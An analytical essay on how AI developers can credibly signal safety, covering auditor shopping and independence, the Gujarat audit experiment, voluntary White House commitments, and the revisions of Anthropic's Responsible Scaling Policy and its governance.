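Suppose an audit passes 90% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones. A pass should then raise a buyer's estimate of the probability that a developer is careful from 50% to 82%. Now suppose developers may hire up to three auditors, one after another, and publish only a favorable report. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, about 49% of careless developers will find one that passes them, and a published pass should raise the estimate to only 67%. Buyers who don't know about the unpublished reports will still estimate 82%.

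Auditors can also win business by being lenient on purpose. This can happen without bribery. If a developer prefers auditors that have been lenient with others, auditors will learn that leniency attracts clients.

Disclosing failed and abandoned audits would reduce the problem, because a buyer could then see, for example, that a published pass came on the third attempt. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests standardized contracts partly for this reason. Developers and evaluators mostly negotiate their own terms and keep them confidential, and some developers do not name the evaluators they use.

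### The conflict when the audited company pays

The audited company usually pays for the audit. A recent standard for AI evaluators requires that the fee not depend on the result, which removes the most obvious incentive to report a favorable one. But an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to favor the company.

An auditor's financial dependence on its clients is harder to limit in AI than in accounting because there are so few AI developers. In other fields, a client that provides 10 or 15% of an audit firm's yearly fees typically counts as a threat to its independence. An auditor that served only six AI developers, all equally large, would get about 17% of its fees from each. *Frontier AI Auditing* says the threshold for AI may have to be higher. It also notes that many qualified people own shares in AI companies. It would forbid lead auditors to hold shares directly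 in a company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

There is also a serious argument for having sellers pay the certifier. Stahl and Strausz (2017) compared certification bought by sellers with certification bought by buyers. When sellers pay, buyers can infer from a missing certificate that the seller probably has something to hide. An inspection bought by a buyer reveals nothing about the sellers that buyer did not inspect. A certifier paid by buyers also gains from keeping the market opaque, because buyers who can already judge quality don't need its services.

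Stahl and Strausz's argument is a reason against having customers commission the audits themselves. But it concerns who pays for an audit and who decides to have one, and is no reason for the developer to also pick the auditor. An experiment in India separated these roles.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Industrial plants with a high potential for pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement over two years, randomly assigning roughly half of 473 plants to the new rules (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

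The researchers made several changes at once for this group. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could not choose their own. The auditors received a flat fee from a central pool. Soon after the audit, independent technicians returned to some of the plants and measured the same pollutants again. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the repeat measurements.

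Audits under the old system provided almost no information. Auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. For particulates, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, when in fact 59% did. Even if every plant they reported was a real violator, 56% of the plants they passed were violators too, barely below the 59% rate among all plants.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. If false passes for particulates fell by the same proportion, the share of passing plants that were violating the standard would drop from 56% to about 20%. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, so the problem lay more in their incentives than in their competence or character.

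Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by a moderate 0.21 standard deviations on average, even though the legal limits had not changed. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made the largest cuts.

The experiment by Duflo and colleagues is probably the best evidence on who should pay an auditor, but it cannot show how much of the effect came from payment, because it introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements at the same time. A reform of AI auditing that copied only central payment might achieve much less.

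Two further differences limit what the experiment can teach AI developers. A second technician can remeasure a chimney's smoke and get a similar number, but two good teams may disagree about whether a developer's monitoring is adequate. The plants also knew that a regulator could act on a bad report, whereas an AI developer mostly has to worry about its customers, who may not read the report.

### Credit ratings before 2008

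Credit rating agencies had the same conflict on a much larger scale. Banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agency to rate them. A bank could show a planned security to several agencies, find out roughly how each would rate it, and pay only the one it hired. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

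The conflict was only one cause, because the agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. But politicians took the conflict seriously enough to attempt reforms. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement under which the agencies would collect a fee for reviewing a security even if the bank then hired another agency. Two years later Senator Al Franken proposed taking the choice of agency away from the banks. Congress dropped his amendment from its financial reform law and asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the matter.

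### Ways to keep auditors honest

Accreditation, in which a trusted body decides who is qualified to audit, is the most familiar remedy. It would help customers who cannot judge an auditor's technical skill any better than they can judge a developer's. It does little about the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their auditors. The US government had formally recognized the main credit rating agencies long before 2008, but that did not make their ratings of mortgage securities accurate.

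Pooled payment would address the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their own auditors. Every developer would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would assign and pay the auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* requires a source of money other than the audited company for level 3. The proposal called for progress toward such alternatives by the end of 2026. So far there is little beyond individual arrangements, such as METR's policy of taking no payment from Anthropic.

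Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where many auditors could do the same job. If only three teams can assess whether a model could sabotage its developer's research, choosing among them by lottery would achieve little, and each team would keep auditing the same few companies. A fund could pay to train more auditors, but training them takes years.

Insurers might also pay for audits. An insurer that covered a developer's accidents would lose money if a lenient auditor let a dangerous practice pass, so it would have a reason to hire a strict one. This requires insurers willing to cover AI risks, and some now exclude them altogether.

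Somebody also has to check the auditors. Brundage and his co-authors want an equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The board inspects accounting firms' work and can bar firms that do it badly. An equivalent for AI could repeat a sample of audits, much as the technicians in Gujarat repeated measurements.

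The penalty needed to deter a false pass depends on how often these repeat audits catch one. Suppose a false pass earns an auditor $1 million in future business, overseers repeat one audit in five, and they recognize half of the false passes they recheck. The auditor then has a 10% chance of being caught, so only a penalty above $10 million will deter it. A small nonprofit could not pay that, so losing its accreditation, and with it all its future work, may be the only penalty large enough.

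In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry organization that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from an essay that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published in July. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA has an advantage over competing auditors because brokers cannot shop around for a more lenient version of it. But if AI developers ran such a body themselves, they would all prefer it to be undemanding. FINRA answers to a government agency, and an AI version would need similar oversight.

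### The White House accord

The US government has so far chosen a looser arrangement. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). They agreed to set up internal controls over what their models can do and how they behave, give the responsible staff enough authority, bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review the results.

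President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it to reporters as a start. Basu (2026) was more critical in the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on December 3. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the White House's wording. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce how it will introduce its internal controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls"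 in place. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

The January deadline is for the rules that each company sets for its own controls, and there is no date for rules about the auditors. Auditors hired in December may also spend their first month without a minimum standard to audit against.

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Because the phrase is "model safety", a company could also hire an auditor who tests its models but never examines its security or release decisions.

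Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the accord for not specifying who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one might hire the firm that had helped design its controls. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would profit from stricter rules, so her preferred solution deserves some caution, but her description of the gap is convincing. Krywko likewise found that no agreed standard exists for a rigorous AI audit.

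### A ranking or a floor

If all six signers hire an auditor, having one will distinguish them only from developers outside the accord, such as Amazon. Universal audits can still do some good by setting a minimum standard, provided that developers that fail face consequences.

In the earlier example, buyers valued a careful developer's service at 100 and a careless one's at 60, and the services cost 85 and 50 to supply. When half the developers were careful, the price was 80, so the careful ones lost money. Suppose an audit with real penalties forces careless developers to do some basic safety work, which raises their service's value to 75 and its cost to 63. Buyers still cannot tell the two types apart, but they will now pay 87.5. Careful developers make 2.5 on each sale and stay in the market. They now break even when 40% of developers are careful, compared with 62.5% before.

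This works only if the audit is cheap. If it cost every developer 2 per sale, the careful ones would make a profit of 0.5 per sale, and if it cost 3, they would lose money again.

A minimum standard also gives developers no reason to exceed it. A careful developer that cut its safety work back to the minimum would save 22 per sale, while in a market of five equal developers the price would fall by only 5. Most developers would eventually settle near the minimum, so its level would matter a great deal, and under the accord each company sets its own.

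Auditors would have to publish more than a pass to reward developers for exceeding the minimum. Labels on household appliances suggest that compulsory schemes can do this better. *Coarse Grades* compares two American energy labels. Energy Star is voluntary and shows only that a product has met a standard. The EnergyGuide label is compulsory for large appliances and gives the expected energy use and its cost. A voluntary scheme, unlike a compulsory one, has to attract participants, and a manufacturer of mediocre refrigerators will accept a pass more readily than an exact, unflattering number.

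AI safety has no standard unit of measurement like kilowatt-hours per year for energy use, and a single score would encourage developers to improve the score rather than safety itself. Auditors could still publish facts that differ between developers: the level of assurance they reached, the parts of the company they could not examine, the serious findings the developer has not yet fixed, and who chose and paid the auditor. The deadlines agreed in December do not require any of this to be made public.

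## Pledges and binding commitments

Developers have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026. These auditors can report on what a developer is doing now. A customer signing a three-year contract also wants to know what the developer will do when a rival releases a better model or a safety test goes badly, and the developer can only make promises about that.

A binding commitment is a promise that someone other than the promiser can enforce, or that the promiser would lose a lot by withdrawing. Outsiders also have to be able to tell when the promise falls due. They can do this for a promise to publish a risk report every six months, but not for a promise to pause "if our models become too dangerous", because only the developer can observe whether that condition has been met.

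### Why sincere promises fail

A developer may break a promise it made sincerely. Suppose a developer promises to hold back any model that fails a safety test, and customers who trust the promise pay it an extra $40 million. Two years later, a model fails. Holding it back would lose the developer $300 million in sales, while releasing it would lose $200 million from customers who leave. The $40 million doesn't affect the decision, because the developer keeps it either way. Releasing the model saves $100 million, so the developer releases it. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that was best when the developer made the promise is no longer best when the developer has to keep it.

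Customers who expect the developer to break its promise won't pay the extra $40 million, so the developer would gain by making the promise harder to break. If its contracts entitled customers to $150 million in refunds, releasing the model would cost $350 million, and the developer wouldn't release it.

In general, a developer that cares only about money will keep a promise if

*d* × *L* ≥ *C*

where *C* is the cost of keeping the promise, *L* is what the developer loses if outsiders learn that it broke it, and *d* is the chance that they learn. An observable trigger raises *d*, and an outside enforcer raises *L*.

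A developer can also withdraw a promise before it falls due, which usually looks better than breaking it. Withdrawal therefore has to carry a substantial penalty too, or the developer can avoid the penalty for breaking the promise by withdrawing it first.

### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, model-weight security and public reporting. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three co-authors scored all 16 companies on their record up to the end of 2024.

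The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements, which arose in about a quarter of cases. A company earned a point only if its own published material showed that it had done what it promised.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, then Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits its scores for individual companies.) The next weakest area, at 34.4%, was rewarding outsiders who report faults.

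Companies did well where disclosure helps sell a model. All 16 had reported what their models could do, but only Google and Inflection had shown that they gave their trust and safety teams adequate resources or authority, which is much closer to the safety work customers cannot see.

These scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. A company that guards its weights well has some reason not to disclose how. But for each of the three security indicators, at least one company met it, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves. The scoring was generous elsewhere. Companies that make no AI-generated images or audio got full marks for labeling such content, and Meta got a point for protecting children even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

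The scores also don't show that the pledges changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the rest, but they may well have had larger safety programs before they signed.

The pledges were weak on every condition for a binding promise. Nobody monitored compliance or could penalize a breach, and the wording was often too vague to tell whether a company had broken its pledge. One pledge, for instance, was to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Wang and her co-authors recommend precise promises, tailored to what each company does, with a public progress report after a fixed period such as six months.

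### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a much more specific promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy consisted largely of if-then commitments. As a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer explains, this means that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place and will delay its work if they are not ready. People who disagree about when such models will arrive can still agree on what should happen if they do.

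Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, modeled loosely on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous microbes. It placed its existing models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic defined those early signs as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks.

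Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic would have to protect its weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. Before releasing one, it would have to let world-class experts try to get dangerous help from it, and they would have to fail. To avoid reaching a new level without noticing, Anthropic would test its models every three months, and also whenever the effective computing power used to train them had grown fourfold.

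Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, the company called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its own policy.

In a footnote to the first version, Anthropic also rejected the excuse that rivals are just as dangerous, writing that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. It allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI.

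The trigger for the pause was fairly precise, but Anthropic ran the tests and interpreted the results. No outsider could enforce the pause, and Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

### What OpenAI and Google promised

OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted frameworks of their own. The Carnegie primer describes all three as they stood in 2024.

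| Developer | Trigger | Promise | Room for judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model reaches the next safety level | Pause training or delay release until specified safeguards are ready | Anthropic interprets its own tests |
| OpenAI | A model still rates "high" or "critical" with its safeguards in place | No release if "high"; no further development if "critical" | OpenAI decides how much the safeguards lower the rating |
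| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | Put release or development on hold, or take other precautions | Google chooses the safeguards case by case |

OpenAI's rule was the easiest to state. It allowed itself to release only models that it rated "medium" or lower, and it rated GPT-4o "medium". But its ratings took safeguards into account, so it could bring a dangerous model under the limit by concluding that the safeguards worked. Google kept the most freedom. It could respond to a warning by designing more precise tests instead of stopping, so an outsider would have found it very hard to show that it had broken its word.

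By early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted safety frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI. California, New York and the European Union have also begun to require large developers to publish one. Their spread probably helps safety overall, but it means that having a framework no longer sets a careful developer apart.

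### The retreat of February 2026

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) loosened the company's promise. It still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it replaced the fixed tests with a broader argument that a model was far enough from the danger thresholds. Anthropic argued that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or raise false alarms. The change also made it harder for outsiders to tell when Anthropic had to act on its promise. Under a new clause, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones.

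The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the general promise to pause. It instead lists safeguards that the whole industry should adopt, and states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promised to keep its existing level 3 protections whatever its rivals do. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

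Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting position. Under the second version, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals didn't match them. Under the third, it begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the world depends on every developer. It says that if one paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Slashdot, summarizing an interview in TIME, quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had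 both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons in its announcement of the new version. Governments had acted more slowly than it hoped. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge. It could therefore no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. And one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards expected at higher levels. The research organization RAND judged in a report that protecting weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

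The argument about rivals is strong as a claim about the world, if they really would carry on, but it is much less useful to a customer. A hospital that chose Anthropic because it did not want to depend on a model without adequate safeguards gains nothing from learning that other companies' models lack them too. Anthropic could also have made this argument in 2023, but it made the promise anyway.

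Many critics accept that the pause had become unworkable but object to Anthropic breaking its promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people relied on the promise, and that a company that breaks a promise should face consequences even when breaking it is the right decision. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly before the pause was due, but he expects the episode to make all such promises harder to believe, including Anthropic's new ones.

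Anthropic's staff had encouraged people to rely on the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, wrote in a reply to the new policy that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the promise bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses, who had himself tied up so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. When someone had complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, had replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Hubinger has since maintained that he meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that they could never change.

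Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting at Anthropic, partly agrees with the critics. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he concedes that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for this. But he never saw a voluntary pause as a central aim of such policies, and he does not believe that such a policy would make any leading developer slow down significantly on its own. If he is right, customers should give little weight to any developer's promise of a long unilateral pause.

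### Was the first version cheap talk?

Parts of the first policy were more than empty promises, because following them clearly burdened Anthropic. To meet the level 3 standard, it built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. The classifiers sometimes blocked harmless requests, so staff had to deal with complaints and decide which customers deserved exemptions. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to this kind of misuse without something very much like the policy.

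Anthropic also acted when the evidence was unclear, switching on the level 3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large trial, it still lacked convincing evidence that the risk was high. A company that treated its promise as mere publicity could easily have cited that uncertainty as a reason to wait.

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to keep it. Karnofsky thought that models might cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models against state-backed attackers by then without halting development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's work almost as severely.

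The condition *d* × *L* ≥ *C* explains the difference fairly well. Missing a safety standard that it had announced would have embarrassed Anthropic, and that was apparently enough to make it build the classifiers, since it describes the cost of the level 3 safeguards as reasonable. But embarrassment was not enough to make it accept a pause of several years, and the cost of pausing had grown with the company. Investors valued Anthropic at around $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it withdrew it, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post. The blogger does not claim that the valuation caused the withdrawal.

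Anthropic itself judged whether a model had crossed a threshold, so threatening a consequence as harsh as a pause also gave it a stronger reason to find that the model hadn't. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to reach such findings, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable ones. Outsiders can't confirm this, because they can't tell an honest judgment from a convenient one when the evidence is ambiguous.

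Raising the penalty for breaking a pledge cannot make the pledge credible while the developer decides whether the penalty applies. Having an outside evaluator such as METR judge whether the pledge's threshold has been crossed would add more credibility.

The first version made a real commitment to moderately expensive safeguards, but Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause with too little penalty. Customers who treated the two commitments as equally firm were mistaken, though Anthropic's staff had given them good reason to do so.

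The new version makes smaller promises that are easier to check. It is easy to check whether a risk report appears within six months, and about once a year an outside reviewer must assess whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. However, a developer can publish every document on time and still do poor safety work. Karnofsky acknowledges that nothing in the policy forces the reports to be good, but hopes outsiders will compare them with those of other companies. Williams and Freund, whose view of the new version improved as they studied it, still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress. They suggest it could have promised a minimum level of staff or money for its safety goals, which would have been fairly cheap for a company that intended to spend the money anyway.

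Anthropic can still revise the policy easily. The board must approve changes in consultation with the Trust, but Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so customers may get no warning. The changelog of version 3.4, dated July 8, 2026, lists four revisions in the four and a half months after version 3.0.

### Who can hold Anthropic to its purpose

A company can try to make its promises more durable by changing who controls it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned public offering, describes three unusual arrangements.

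Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives directors a defense if shareholders complain about an expensive delay, but it hardly forces them to delay, because they can defend many different decisions as a reasonable balance.

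The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power because it holds a special class of shares that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they would personally lose none of the $300 million that a delayed model costs in the earlier example. That makes them plausible enforcers if they learn about problems in time and are willing to act.

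The founders will have a single share that carries no right to profits but has 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Outside investors therefore cannot vote the founders down for delaying or rushing a launch. The arrangement protects careful and careless management equally well, so its value as a signal depends on what people already think of the founders.

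Other shareholders can do little to enforce the Trust's terms. To sue, an investor or group of investors must have held at least 10% of a defined class of voting shares for a year and must keep that stake throughout the lawsuit, according to Sharma (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. If the shares that count made up half of that value, 10% of them would cost about $48 billion. The trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share can also enforce the agreement, but outsiders would most likely want to enforce it against these same parties. Sharma notes that the restrictions apply to enforcing the Trust and leave shareholders some other remedies.

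The record so far gives only limited reassurance, because Anthropic's governance structure did not preserve the company's best-known safety promise. The board unanimously approved the third version of the scaling policy, and the policy's own rules required it to consult the Trust first. The trustees may simply have found Anthropic's argument convincing.

In routine cases, Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for its scaling policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and tell the board and the Trust afterwards. Both bodies must approve the report in advance only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. This safeguard is useful because it covers the argument Anthropic will be most tempted to use. Sharma asks what would happen if management, the board and the Trust disagreed.

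He proposes that investors check who has the authority to stop a release, whether the company has the money to sustain a delay, and what happens to managers who go ahead regardless. To test whether the company has the money, a finance chief could work out what a 90-day delay would do to its cash, customer contracts and staff pay. A promise to delay is hard to believe if the delay would cause a financial crisis.

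Large customers can enforce safety promises themselves if they write them into their contracts. Sharma suggests that they ask for notice when protections change, a right to have problems fixed, and a way out of the contract. A bank with such terms could enforce them without owning shares or relying on the Trust to act. The $150 million in refunds that changed the developer's decision in the earlier example would come from contracts of this kind. Individual subscribers lack the bargaining power to get these terms.

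### Promises that depend on rivals

When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, it kept some narrower ones that depend on its competitors. They cover what it calls highly capable models, such as one that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match their safeguards, delaying until it does. If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

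There is a good theoretical case for promises of this form. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modeled a race between two teams for a prize, which they split if they finish together. A team that skips precautions works *s* times as fast, but has a probability *p* of a disaster in which it loses everything. If *s* is 1.5, *p* is 50% and the prize is worth 100 per round to a team that takes precautions and wins alone, the average payoffs, leaving out some small costs and earnings along the way, are roughly as follows.

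| What this team does | If its rival takes precautions | If its rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Takes precautions | 50 | 0 |
| Skips precautions | 75 | 37.5 |

Each team earns more by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both took them. In the model, this conflict arises when *p* is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 33% and 78% here. A team that promises to take precautions whatever happens risks earning 0, and Anthropic raises the same objection to pausing alone.

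Suppose instead that each team promises to take precautions only if the other does too, and that the penalty for breaking the agreement is more than 25. Both can then sign and get 50, because cheating would get them less. If one refuses, both skip precautions and get 37.5, as they would have without the offer, so offering the agreement is safe. Han and colleagues found that such voluntary agreements work well as long as somebody punishes teams that sign and then cheat. Because teams can decline to sign when the risk of disaster is low, the agreements harm useful innovation less than punishing every risk would.

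AI developers don't meet the model's conditions. There are more than two developers, and a single refusal may be enough to undo an agreement. In the model, a team can punish another for cheating by slowing it down. No AI company can lawfully do this to a rival, and no government has agreed to do it on a company's behalf. The model also leaves out the harm a disaster would do to anyone outside the teams.

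Developers cannot see each other's safety work much better than customers can. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply, and will have to use its judgment. It also decides what counts as "clear" or "strong" evidence. To tell whether the promise applied, a customer would have to know how careful both Anthropic and its competitors are.

A promise that developers rarely have to keep costs them little. In the earlier example, a promise to test every model had an expected cost of 10 per sale for a careful developer and 50 for a careless one, and being trusted was worth 40. If the promise applies only when all rivals take equivalent precautions, and there is a 10% chance of that, the expected costs fall to 1 and 5, so both types of developer will make it. The promise would distinguish careful developers from careless ones only if the condition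 were at least 80% likely to hold.

Anthropic published a report on AI's growing role in AI development in June 2026, three days after confirming that it had filed confidentially to sell shares. According to the blog Tech Trenches, the company would pause if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. The blogger calls this a pledge that "never has to be kept", arguing that at least one competitor will always refuse.

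Anthropic's conditional offer has some value as a signal, because it gives rivals and governments something definite to accept, and Anthropic would look bad if they accepted and it then backed out. But the offer requires very little of Anthropic until somebody can verify what all the leading developers are doing. A developer that wanted its offer to be evidence of care could open its own training runs to inspection without waiting for its rivals, and pay to develop the methods that would let others do the same.

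## Withheld models, refused contracts and public warnings

A conditional promise costs a developer little until the condition arises. Keeping a finished model off the market, or turning down a customer over how it wants to use the model, costs the developer income immediately, and the developer can't recover that income by changing its mind later. Outsiders can often read about these sacrifices in the news. The sacrifices are weaker evidence of care than they appear if the developer received something valuable in return.

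### The visible cost and the real one

Suppose a developer has a finished model that would earn $300 million in its first two months. It announces that the model is too dangerous to sell and lets only a few vetted companies use it, for which they pay $40 million. The chips that would have run the model run older models instead and bring in $200 million. The announcement also gets weeks of newspaper coverage, which would have cost $50 million to match with advertising. These benefits total $290 million, so withholding the model costs the developer $10 million, far less than the $300 million it appears to give up.

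A loss that small wouldn't distinguish the two types of developer. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $40 million to either type, and the careful developer would also pay $100 million to avoid the harm its model might do to strangers. If withholding the model costs $10 million, both types will withhold it. If it costs between $40 million and $140 million, only the careful one will. Above $140 million, neither will. Outsiders can therefore learn from the decision only if they have a rough idea of the real cost, which they seldom do.

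### Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, months after OpenAI's ChatGPT had become a worldwide success. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up the race between AI developers. "Decoding Intentions", a CSET paper, describes the delay as a credible signal because Anthropic gave up more revenue and attention the longer it waited. The paper argues that the system card for GPT-4 did less to convince people of OpenAI's commitment to safety. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and Sam Altman complained to her about the comparison.

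Two reasons to question CSET's reading are stronger than Altman's annoyance. Few outsiders knew about the delay while it lasted, so it could hardly have convinced customers in 2022. Anthropic may also have thought it was giving up much less than it turned out to be, because nobody knew before ChatGPT how popular a chatbot would be.

Some commentators also doubt that the delay slowed the race. They suspect that OpenAI's staff heard about Claude or saw a demonstration, and that this encouraged them to build ChatGPT, although one person who favored this explanation gave it a probability of only about 30%. Others reply that OpenAI alone decided to release ChatGPT. Even if the delay achieved nothing, an outsider could reasonably infer from it that Anthropic's managers in 2022 were willing to let a rival go first. The delay is weaker evidence about the much larger company that Anthropic has since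 become.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. *The Deferral Trap*, an article on the governance of AI adoption, explains that Anthropic judged the model too good at hacking for a broad release. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected technology companies access so that they could repair their software before attackers obtained similar models. LLM Stats, a website that tracks AI models, counted 12 partners and 40 other vetted organizations. It also noted that Anthropic's scaling policy did not require the restriction, so the restriction was voluntary.

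Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its best model and promised participants $100 million in free use. But it valued that use at its own prices of $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. In June, Anthropic charged $10 for input and $50 for output for Fable 5, the powerful model it released to everyone (Quartz, 2026). At those prices, the same use would have cost $40 million.

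*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, granted that Anthropic's caution might be justified but saw "elements of a publicity stunt" in it. The article argued that a developer loses little by creating a buzz before launch while its model outperforms rivals. OpenAI had set a precedent in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 because of possible misuse and released it nine months later.

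The publicity was considerable. According to *Release tension*, the US treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve summoned the country's biggest banks to discuss the risks. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI announced a hacking version of GPT-5.4, also for vetted users only. Once several developers restrict their models this way, a restricted release no longer distinguishes one developer from another.

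Anthropic may also have lacked the chips to serve everyone. When it launched Fable 5, it planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge separately for it until supply caught up with demand. A company short of chips would have had some reason to limit access to an expensive new model in April, even a harmless one.

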